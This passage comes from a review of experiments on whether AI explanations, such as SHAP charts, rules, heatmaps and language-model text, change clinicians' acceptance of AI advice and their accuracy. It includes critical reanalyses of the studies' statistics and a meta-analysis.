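The benefit may also have come from putting the explanation into words. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format*, Rago and colleagues found that format often mattered more than content. The text may instead have supplied information that clinicians miss in a SHAP chart. The cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP, but some found the axis labels and units unclear at first. One said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Participants also suggested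 marking the normal range for each measurement.

The transfusion experiment measured how much clinicians accepted the AI's advice, not whether their decisions were good. Suppose a clinician plans to order two units of blood, the AI recommends six, and the patient needs three. With a weight of advice of 0.5, the clinician would order four units. A more persuasive explanation that raised the weight to 0.7 would bring the order to almost five, further from what the patient needs.

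Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had found a similar effect three years earlier in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*. They recruited 28 healthcare workers online, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant estimated two patients' chances of a heart attack from their past diagnoses, then saw the AI's prediction and estimated again. For one patient, the display also marked the diagnoses that had influenced the prediction, showed missing diagnoses that would have changed it, and summarised both in writing. The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it (*p* = 0.002), so at least half of the participants did not change their estimates when they saw only the prediction.

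The AI predicted a heart attack for every patient and was always right, so the experiment tested only whether explanations make people accept correct advice. The measure also has two flaws. Panigutti and colleagues treated the prediction "heart attack" as advice to estimate 100%, although a model can reasonably predict an event that is far from certain. They also ignored the direction of each change, so a participant who lowered an estimate from 60% to 50%, away from the advice, would get a weight of 10/40 = 0.25 instead of −0.25.

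The participants did not report more trust in the explained version or a significantly stronger intention to use it, and most were dissatisfied with the explanation. They still moved towards the advice, which Panigutti and colleagues suggest may be a form of automation bias.

### Rules, attributions and wrong advice

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues compared SHAP with two alternatives, using models that predict whether a patient with COVID-19 needs to be in hospital. The first, AraucanaXAI, generates artificial patients who resemble the real one, fits a small decision tree to them, and turns the real patient's path through the tree into an if–then rule. Unlike a rule-based score, this rule is a post-hoc explanation of a black-box model, and in two of the 50 cases the tree disagreed with that model. The second is a Bayesian network, a separate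 model that represents how findings and outcomes depend on one another.

Ten clinicians, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases, each judged ten real patients. They saw all three explanations for every patient, rated how understandable and useful each one was, and said whether they agreed with the prediction. SHAP was the most popular overall, and the Bayesian network had the lowest ratings. Infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their judgements, but emergency physicians preferred it in 44% and chose the rules in 36%. One emergency physician said the rules resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors use in their heads.

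Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, yet the clinicians agreed with 86% of all predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

This looks like severe over-reliance, but the design makes it hard to interpret:

- The clinicians gave no unaided answer and saw no prediction without an explanation, so there is no baseline.
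- The five correct predictions always came first, which gave clinicians a reason to trust the AI before it started making mistakes.
- The reference standard was whether doctors had admitted the patient during the pandemic. Some of the "wrong" predictions may have been reasonable, and the two clinicians who thought aloud found these cases much harder to classify.

The clinicians saw the three explanations together, so the experiment also can't show which explanation influenced a decision. It supports a conclusion about the preferences of ten people at one hospital.

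The antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues is a better comparison of rules and attributions, because its 220 clinicians saw only one kind of explanation at a time, with both right and wrong advice. A score of 1 means the clinician always chose a drug the experts considered best. The last column combines the published averages for correct and wrong recommendations, weighted two to one to match what the clinicians saw.

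| | Right advice | Wrong advice | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Placebo explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Influential features | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 without advice, and all the combined scores are close to that. Neither the advice as a whole nor any explanation of correct advice made a significant difference.

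Wrong advice with a list of influential features was the only combination that made clinicians perform significantly worse than they did alone (*p* = 0.004). The drop was smaller with prescribing rules and not significant. This does not prove that rules are safer, because Jacobs and colleagues found no significant difference between the two explanations. Their averages differed by 0.065, or about 1.8 standard errors if the averages are treated as independent. Still, the result is consistent with the optometrist experiment, where clinicians accepted wrong advice most often when they saw a feature list.

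The rules may have had an unfair advantage. Two psychopharmacologists wrote them as general guidance, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia, and included reasons to avoid a drug. Unlike a points score, the rules therefore gave clinicians medical information from outside the model, which could have helped them notice a bad recommendation.

In both experiments, clinicians who were more familiar with AI tended to follow its advice less. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were extremely familiar with it. In Bergomi and colleagues' experiment, the three clinicians who knew something about AI agreed with 70% to 80% of predictions, less than most of their colleagues. Following the advice less did not necessarily improve accuracy, however.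 In the antidepressant experiment, greater familiarity was associated with slightly lower accuracy (*r* = −0.19).

### More detailed explanations

A fuller explanation might help clinicians catch errors even if a short one doesn't. *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) tested this with a system that predicts the risk of sepsis. A static display summarised the most important features and interpreted them in clinical terms, while an interactive one let clinicians query the model in several ways. Seventeen clinicians, including six physicians, judged three patients with each display, in counterbalanced order. In each set of three, two of the system's predictions were right and one was wrong.

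Accuracy after seeing the AI's advice was 72.5% with the static display and 74.5% with the interactive one. With 51 decisions per display, the difference is one decision, with a 95% interval of −15.7 to +17.6 percentage points. Participants found the static display easier to use (85.9 vs. 71.3 on a 100-point usability scale), and it took less time and mental effort.

With both displays, participants moved towards the AI's advice even when it was wrong, so their accuracy rose on patients for whom the AI was right and fell on the others. The largest fall was 40 percentage points, for false alarms in the interactive display.

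Fredriksdotter and colleagues also report that 65% of participants showed appropriate scepticism towards the wrong prediction with the static display, compared with 47% with the interactive one. The whole difference came from the ten clinicians without intensive care experience, of whom five (50%) were sceptical with the static display and two (20%) with the interactive one. Six of the seven experienced clinicians (86%) were sceptical with each display. Even if three inexperienced clinicians became less sceptical with the interactive display and none became more so, an exact McNemar test would give *p* = 0.25. Fredriksdotter and colleagues did not test differences by experience. They recommend starting with a simple display and offering interactive features on request, which is sensible for usability, but the evidence that interaction makes inexperienced clinicians more credulous is weak.

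The experiment had no condition with a bare prediction. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, included one. Their 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The model analysed images instead of clinical measurements, but the experiment is useful here because it added information step by step. Everyone went through the same five blocks of ten images in the same order:

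| Block | What the clinician saw | Accuracy compared with the bare diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | Lower |
| 2 | The AI's diagnosis | – |
| 3 | Probabilities for all three diagnoses as well | +0.5 points (*p* = 0.835) |
| 4 | The tumour's estimated location as well | −7.3 points (*p* = 0.005) |
| 5 | Areas of high and low confidence in the location as well | −6.8 points (*p* = 0.009) |

Clinicians also found the fullest version harder to understand than the diagnosis alone, and took about 55% longer to decide with it. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the simplest version was best overall and that explanations can do more harm than good.

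The fixed order weakens this conclusion, because clinicians had judged 40 images before they reached the fullest explanation and may have been tired. Rezaeian and colleagues also do not report matching the blocks for difficulty or AI accuracy. The AI was 81% accurate overall, but each block had only ten images, so one extra AI mistake could account for most of a seven-point fall.

The answer format may have inflated the benefit of AI over working alone. In the unaided block, clinicians chose a diagnosis. In the other blocks, they rated their agreement with the AI and had to choose a diagnosis only if they disagreed, so accepting the advice took less work than rejecting it.

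### Treatment decisions in intensive care

Two experiments from 2023 found that explanations hardly changed what intensive care clinicians did. Both used versions of the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. The model sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements, then recommends for each group the treatment with the best chance of survival, as estimated from past records.

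Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 clinicians to treat four patients while thinking aloud. The clinicians saw no AI advice for the first patient, a written recommendation for the second, the recommendation plus a SHAP chart for the third, and a chart of alternative treatments for the fourth. The researchers randomised the patients but kept the displays in this order. Clinicians chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with each AI display, compared with 33% when they could not see the recommendation.

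The clinicians nevertheless rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the SHAP chart than when they saw the recommendation alone (*p* = 0.018), and said it increased their confidence more. They also tended to find cases harder when they saw an explanation, perhaps because it gave them more to think about.

With 24 decisions per display, an agreement rate of 42% has a 95% interval from about 24% to 61%, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Full agreement was also a crude measure of influence, because half of the clinicians "negotiated" with the AI, for example by accepting its advice on one drug but not the other, or by agreeing with the treatment but postponing it.

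The larger experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, included 86 intensive care doctors. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 12 patients. Depending on the case, they saw the patient's data either alone or with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses and five important features. The researchers compared prescriptions for the same patient across these conditions.

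AI advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour without the features and 85 ml per hour with them. For vasopressors, the shift was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed advice that came with an explanation.

The SHAP chart showed why the model had put a patient in a particular group, and the list of five features in the prescribing experiment showed the measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. Neither explained why the recommended treatment was better than another. One clinician who saw the SHAP chart asked why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would be a reason to start fluids, which the chart did not explain, and rejected the advice. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about explanations that give a reason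 for the treatment.

#### What doctors looked at

The same London group then tested whether doctors turn to explanations when the advice seems dangerous. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put 19 physicians in a simulated intensive care unit with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician treated six patients while wearing eye-tracking glasses. They prescribed doses, saw the AI's advice alongside four kinds of explanation, and could then change their prescriptions. The advice was safe for four patients and contained an extreme overdose or underdose for the other two.

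Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe (*p* = 0.002). Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real. Physicians' ratings of the explanations were again unrelated to their behaviour, measured here by how much they looked at the explanations.

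The physicians mostly seem to have recognised unsafe advice on vasopressors. Their final doses differed from the AI's by 0.04 units when its advice was safe and by 0.30 units when it was unsafe. The explanations could not have helped them tell the difference, because Nagendran and colleagues showed the same explanations for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The experiment therefore can't show whether a faithful explanation of a bad recommendation would alert doctors to the error.

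The companion study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, reports that physicians changed at least one dose in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's advice. They were clearly willing to reconsider their doses, but this figure does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice.

### Why the results differ

Four of these experiments compared explained advice with bare advice and measured how closely clinicians followed it:

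| Experiment | Explanation | Followed more closely than bare advice? | Measure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | SHAP, then clinical text as well | Yes, especially with the text | Movement from own first answer | Not part of the measure |
| Panigutti and colleagues | Marked diagnoses and text | Yes | Movement from own first answer | Advice always right |
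| Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) | SHAP chart of the patient's group | No clear difference | Same treatment as the AI | No agreed answer |
| *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* | Five typical measurements | No clear difference | Dose compared with other doctors' | No agreed answer |

The two experiments that found an effect compared each clinician's final answer with that clinician's own first answer. This removes much of the variation between clinicians, which is large in sepsis care. In the eye-tracking experiment, physicians' first fluid doses differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml per hour. An experiment that compares different doctors could miss an explanation's effect of 20 or 30 ml among differences that large. However, asking for a second answer right after an explanation may suggest to participants that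 they should change their first one.

The explanations also differed in content, as both experiments with a clear effect included written reasons related to the prediction, while the intensive care explanations described how the model had grouped the patient. The intensive care advice was also harder to accept, because Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately chose patients for whom the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done. An explanation may persuade a clinician who is already inclined to agree, but fail when the advice contradicts the clinician's training. These differences occur together, so we can't tell from the existing results which matters most.

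The experiments also produced conflicting results on whether clinicians' opinions predict their behaviour. The intensive care researchers found no relationship between how useful doctors considered an explanation and how they responded to it. In the transfusion experiment, ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability all correlated with acceptance. If the transfusion researchers combined the three versions in that analysis, the correlation could arise because the fuller versions raised both ratings and acceptance, even if clinicians who rated a given version higher were no more likely to follow its advice.

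The results on wrong advice are more consistent, as none of these experiments found that explanations helped clinicians reject it. However, only the antidepressant experiment compared wrong advice with and without an explanation, and its advice and explanations were simulated.

Almost none of this research tests rule-based scores. The tree-based rules described a black-box model, and the prescribing rules came from human experts. No experiment in this group that used SHAP or another feature attribution also tested a model that adds up points. The evidence for that comparison comes from the optometrist experiment.

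## Experiments with medical images and written explanations, and pooled results

For medical images, the usual counterpart of a feature list is a *heatmap*, which colours the regions that most influenced the model's prediction. Other displays show similar images from past patients, and language models can explain a diagnosis in writing.

### Heatmaps and similar images

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, reports that a model's prediction raised the average accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons in Canada by 5.2 percentage points, and that a heatmap added little. Between October 2021 and February 2022, the surgeons decided whether each brain tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the prediction,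 and again after seeing the heatmap.

| Who was right | Before AI | After the prediction | After the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon and AI | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Only the AI | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| Only the surgeon | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| Neither | 39 | 47 | 46 |

After seeing the prediction, surgeons corrected 36 of the 94 mistakes that the AI could have fixed and changed 8 of the 50 right answers that it contradicted. The heatmap led to only 13 more changes, nine for the better and four for the worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that it did little because it gave no reasons and described no clinical features, so surgeons could not use it to spot a wrong prediction. Two-thirds of surgeons wanted to see the heatmap for fewer than 30% of the scans, though they were more likely to want it when they disagreed with the AI.

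The counts also suggest that the published averages slightly overstate the gain from the prediction. Six surgeons dropped out, four of them after only two or three scans, but the averages give each of them the same weight as a surgeon who read all 25. If every decision counts equally, accuracy rises from 82.5% to 86.2% with the prediction and 86.8% with the heatmap. The gain from the prediction is then 3.7 percentage points instead of 5.2.

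In the sonographer study, Nicolson and colleagues tested a more informative display. Their model estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of its training images. The explanation showed the matching regions side by side, so that a clinician could see that the fetus looked like one of a known age. Ten clinicians estimated ages from 65 images in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimate (*p* = 0.008) and 14.3 days with the explanation as well (*p* = 0.6).

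The last change varied greatly between clinicians:

| Change in average error when the explanation was added | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| Fell by 5.9 to 7.1 days | 3 |
| Fell by 0.2 to 2.8 days | 3 |
| Rose by 0.4 to 1.2 days | 2 |
| Rose by 4.4 to 4.6 days | 2 |

The published *p*-values come from tests for independent groups, although the same clinicians took part in every stage. A paired test on the ten clinicians' changes gives *p* = 0.35 and a 95% interval from a fall of 4.5 days to a rise of 1.7 days. The explanation could therefore have had a useful average benefit that the sample was too small to detect.

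Some of the spread is due to chance. If errors on single images have a standard deviation of 15 days, the difference between two averages of 65 images would have a standard deviation of up to 2.6 days, even for a clinician whose real accuracy did not change. The observed changes had a standard deviation of 4.3 days, so some clinicians probably responded differently from others. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit.

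Two clinicians responded to the explanations in opposite ways. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. The other's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. "They made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought," this second clinician wrote of the explanations. The model was more accurate than the clinicians, so explanations that made a clinician agree with it less tended to make that clinician less accurate.

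Clinicians always went through the stages in the same order and saw the explanation on their third look at each image, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally measure the fetus and consult a growth chart, and no one trains to judge age by eye.

#### When the advice is wrong

Neither experiment had enough wrong predictions to show whether an explanation protects clinicians from them, but two larger experiments examined this directly. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians simulated advice on chest X-rays, explained either by marking the relevant region or by showing typical examples of the diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with marked regions and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively.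 Marked regions also led physicians to spend less time considering the advice. The experiment only compared the two explanations with each other, so it cannot show whether either was better than none.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested AI advice with and without heatmaps on 457 hospital clinicians diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased and relied on an irrelevant feature such as the patient's age. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time unaided. Biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without a heatmap and 9.1 points with one, a difference that was not significant. Advice from the ordinary models raised accuracy by 2.9 points without a heatmap and 4.4 points with one. The heatmaps therefore did not prevent most of the harm from biased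 advice, although one of the main arguments for showing them is that they reveal when a model relies on the wrong features.

Dermatologists may respond better to explanations in their own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that marks regions of a skin image and explains its classification in text. Dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more than they did with ordinary AI. In a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues also report a gain in accuracy. This is an exception to the pattern in the other image experiments, plausibly because the explanations use familiar clinical language.

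### Explanations written by language models

A written explanation can name a clinical sign and connect it to a diagnosis, which a heatmap can't do. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues is the best evidence that such explanations help specialists. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning did better than those who saw only a diagnosis, and were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (*p* = 0.001). Neither the diagnosis alone nor a list of five possible diagnoses produced a significant gain over working without AI.

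Spitzer and colleagues attribute the advantage to radiologists' ability to check the reasoning and override mistakes, but their figures only partly support this. The ranges below show how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| | Plain diagnosis | List of diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
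| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Radiologists resisted wrong diagnoses just as well with a plain diagnosis as with step-by-step reasoning, and far better with either than with a list. The reasoning seems to have helped more than the plain diagnosis because radiologists accepted right answers more often with it, and because that version of the model gave more right answers. The list looked much worse overall, but on the cases where all three versions were right or all were wrong, accuracy was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis.

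The experiment used GPT-4, which is several generations old. The "plain" answers averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step ones. Some plain answers contained a short rationale, so the plain condition was not strictly free of explanation.

#### The skin-disease experiments

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same image model for every prediction and changed only the explanation. Each participant saw one of four displays: the prediction with its confidence level, with a heatmap, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with an explanation that a language model had written to justify the prediction. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

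In the first experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether each of 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's advice.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
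| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The simplest interpretation is that each explanation made people follow the AI's advice more, whether or not it was correct. In the transfusion experiment, a written clinical interpretation also increased clinicians' acceptance of the AI's advice.

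The written explanation still came out ahead overall because the AI was right five times out of six. It added 4.8 points to the benefit of right advice and 6.5 points to the harm of wrong advice. If people behaved in the same way with a weaker model, the explanation would stop paying off when the model's accuracy fell below

6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 58%.

That calculation gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm. The evidence that the displays differ is also modest. The extra harm from the written explanation when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (*p* = 0.035), but the overall differences between displays were not.

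In one of the misleading explanations, the AI had called a benign mole a melanoma. The reason given was that the two halves of the mole did not match, which was a fair description of an abnormal but harmless mole. A reader without training could not have known that this sign was inconclusive. People also found written explanations more persuasive than the other kinds when three dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

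The second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians on a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, and the AI was correct on an average of 79% of them. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. Zewe writes in the MIT News report *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. That is true of the averages, but the difference between the written explanation and the prediction alone was −8.1 points, with a 95% interval from −20.7 to +4.4, so the written explanation may have been no worse.

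Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any display, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the physicians were right only about one time in nine and their accuracy could not fall much. Wrong advice could also replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which doesn't affect accuracy. The public started at about 70% on a question with two options, so their accuracy could fall much further.

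The researchers' measure of deference has a related problem. They called participants deferential if they were wrong on every image that the AI got wrong. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would miss both images 78% of the time if there were two, and all three 69% of the time if there were three, even without looking at the AI's advice. The finding that deferential physicians were less accurate unaided is therefore partly built into the definition. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The students were significantly more likely to be deferential than the physicians (*p* = 0.037), but less accurate students would look more deferential for the same reason.

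A written explanation had one benefit for physicians, whose confidence was more closely related to their accuracy with the explanation (*r* = 0.49) than without AI (*r* = 0.08).

Showing the AI's suggestion first may also increase deference. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, reports that physicians deferred more when the suggestion came first, especially with written explanations, where the share of deferential physicians rose by 19 percentage points. The 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of display and order, or about 19 per group, so the increase amounts to roughly four people. Final accuracy did not differ significantly by order (*p* = 0.57). The effect on deference was in the same direction as in the veterinary experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, where radiologists who answered first followed the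 AI less.

The radiology and skin experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the radiology experiment, the advice with step-by-step reasoning was also more accurate, whereas the language model in the skin experiments was required to generate arguments for whatever the image model predicted. The radiologists also worked in their own specialty, while the primary care physicians saw images they could rarely diagnose.

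#### The layout of the text

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the arrangement of a written explanation matters. Twenty-two general practitioners in China each diagnosed 40 patients with lung disease using a conversational AI. The explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or a passage with key phrases highlighted. The AI made few mistakes in some blocks and more in others, and the researchers counterbalanced the order of the blocks.

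The layout changed how long physicians took, how much effort they reported and how much they trusted the AI. The decision tree took the least mental effort, and the flowchart took the most time. Physicians trusted the AI most with highlighted text, which was also their favourite layout, although the researchers had expected it to produce the least trust. The layout did not significantly affect accuracy.

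Accuracy had little room to change, however. Physicians chose from three options and were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. Every condition also included an explanation, so the experiment did not compare advice with and without one.

### What the pooled results show

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many experiments and can reveal effects too small for any one of them to detect. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments from 27 papers. In each experiment, separate groups of people made decisions that were either right or wrong. One group received advice with an explanation, and another received either advice without an explanation or no support.

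The experiments used different tasks, so Haag divided each difference in accuracy by the standard deviation of people's scores. A result of 0.5 means the average person in one group scored half a standard deviation higher than the average person in the other. The last column below converts the results into the chance that a randomly chosen person with explained advice outperforms a randomly chosen person without it, assuming scores are normally distributed.

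| Comparison | Standard deviations | 95% interval | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64% |
| Explained and bare advice, all experiments | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 53% |
| Explained and bare advice, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 51% |
| Explained and bare advice, some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 53% |
| Explained and bare advice, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 58% |

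Most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice rather than the explanation. The optometrists' results, converted in the same way, fit this closely. The feature list improved accuracy by 0.56 standard deviations over working unaided and by 0.10 over advice without an explanation. The rule-based score improved it by 0.67 and 0.20, respectively.

A single clinician study is very unlikely to detect an effect of 0.09, because a comparison of two separate groups would need about 1,900 people in each group for 80% power.

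The risk-of-bias ratings make even the pooled effect of 0.09 doubtful. They depend on things such as whether researchers assigned people to groups at random, excluded participants afterwards or could have reported results selectively. Experiments with more of these problems showed larger benefits from explanations, and the difference between the three levels of risk was significant (*p* = 0.02). Without the high-risk experiments, the pooled effect was 0.07 and no longer significant, but only four experiments were rated high-risk. The results for the middle group are also inconsistent, because Haag gives a *p*-value of 0.02 with an interval that includes zero.

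Compared with advice alone, feature attributions improved accuracy by 0.11 standard deviations and example-based explanations improved it by 0.07, while counterfactuals changed it by −0.02. The three effects did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.49). Most of the experiments used post-hoc explanations, so Haag could not compare them with models that are readable from the start. The meta-analysis therefore does not show whether a rule-based score is better than feature attributions.

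#### How far the participants resemble clinicians

In the pooled experiments, people judged such things as whether a borrower would repay a loan, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether an online comment was toxic or whether a meal contained too much fat. Other tasks involved beer reviews, furniture prices and species of wild bee. Participants in such experiments usually have little specialist knowledge, face no serious consequences and are using the AI for the first time.

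Clinicians might gain more from explanations because they can check a stated reason against their training, or less because they already know which findings matter. The skin-disease experiments suggest that the same written explanation can affect doctors and the public differently, so the pooled figure may be too high or too low for clinicians.

Haag also excluded within-subject experiments because learning and carryover make their results hard to combine with the others. This is reasonable, but it rules out many clinician studies. The optometrist, neurosurgeon and sonographer experiments would all have been ineligible.

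Pooling also hides real differences between the results comparing advice with and without explanations. About half of the variation among them was not due to sampling error. When Haag removed five unusual results, that share fell to 15% and the average effect was 0.10. A small average benefit therefore seems to hold across most of these tasks, with a few exceptions in both directions.

#### The quality of imaging studies

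No comparable pooled estimate exists for clinicians. The nearest equivalent is the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, which covers 51 studies where health professionals evaluated explanations. The review describes such evaluation as "methodologically fragile". It excluded another 90 papers because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

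The reviewers rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as having a high risk of bias, regardless of its design, and studies with 10 to 19 clinicians as having a moderate risk. The reviewers admit that these limits are somewhat arbitrary because they come from research on expert panels and interviews. A study with 20 clinicians can avoid being marked down for its size and still be far too small to detect the effects that Haag found.

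In several of the 51 studies, explanations based on examples or clinical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions. Heatmaps and other attributions improved opinions more consistently than decisions, which agrees with the neurosurgeon and dermatologist experiments. But the reviewers did not pool effect sizes, and the studies differed in their tasks and models. The pattern is therefore a reason to test these explanations side by side, not evidence that one kind is better.

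### Comparing the team with the AI alone

AI advice can make clinicians more accurate even when clinicians make the AI's answers worse. Three of the experiments show the difference:

| | Unaided | Bare advice | Explained advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optometrists, accuracy | 51% | 58% | 60% (list), 62% (score) | 80% |
| Neurosurgeons, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Sonographers, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | 9.4 days |

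Only the neurosurgeons matched the AI. Jin and colleagues found no evidence that the neurosurgeons surpassed it, either with the prediction alone (*p* = 0.59) or with the heatmap (*p* = 0.33). In the radiology experiment, the language model by itself outperformed every group. The primary care physicians' first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time with AI, although they could have reached roughly 79% by copying the AI. Their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time, so many of them seem to have listed the AI's suggestion second or third.

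Matching the AI is also a modest goal, because people and models make different mistakes. In 720 of the neurosurgeons' 759 decisions, at least one of the surgeon's initial answer and the AI's answer was right. Always knowing which to believe would therefore have given 94.9% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for copying the AI every time and 86.8% for the surgeons' final answers. A perfect explanation could have added about 8 points to the surgeons' final accuracy, while the heatmap added less than one.

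The gap between clinicians and AI is now much larger on some tasks. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

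With a gap of 47 points, accuracy mostly measures how often physicians accept the advice. If they adopted the AI's answer in a randomly chosen half of the very hard cases, their accuracy would be 59.5%. An explanation that persuaded them to adopt it in 60% of cases would raise this to 64.2%, even if it didn't help them tell good advice from bad. The same increase in adoption would have raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy by only about half a point.

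Improving on the AI also becomes harder for a physician. Suppose the physician and the AI make their mistakes independently. In 100 very hard cases, only the AI would be right in about 53 and only the physician in about six. Overruling the AI in a random ten of those 59 cases would correct about one mistake and introduce about nine. An explanation would have to direct the physician to the six cases the physician gets right, and even then the team would reach only 89% accuracy. Cases the AI gets wrong are probably hard for physicians too, so there may be fewer than six such cases.

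Besides the AI's accuracy on the same cases, researchers should therefore report how often clinicians were right when they overruled it.

A model that is more accurate than clinicians overall can be less accurate than they are on patients for whom it works badly, as happened in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues. Average accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. If physicians reject an AI's dangerous advice, keeping them in charge could be worthwhile even if the model scored higher on average. Physicians in the simulated intensive care unit mostly seem to have rejected such advice about vasopressors.
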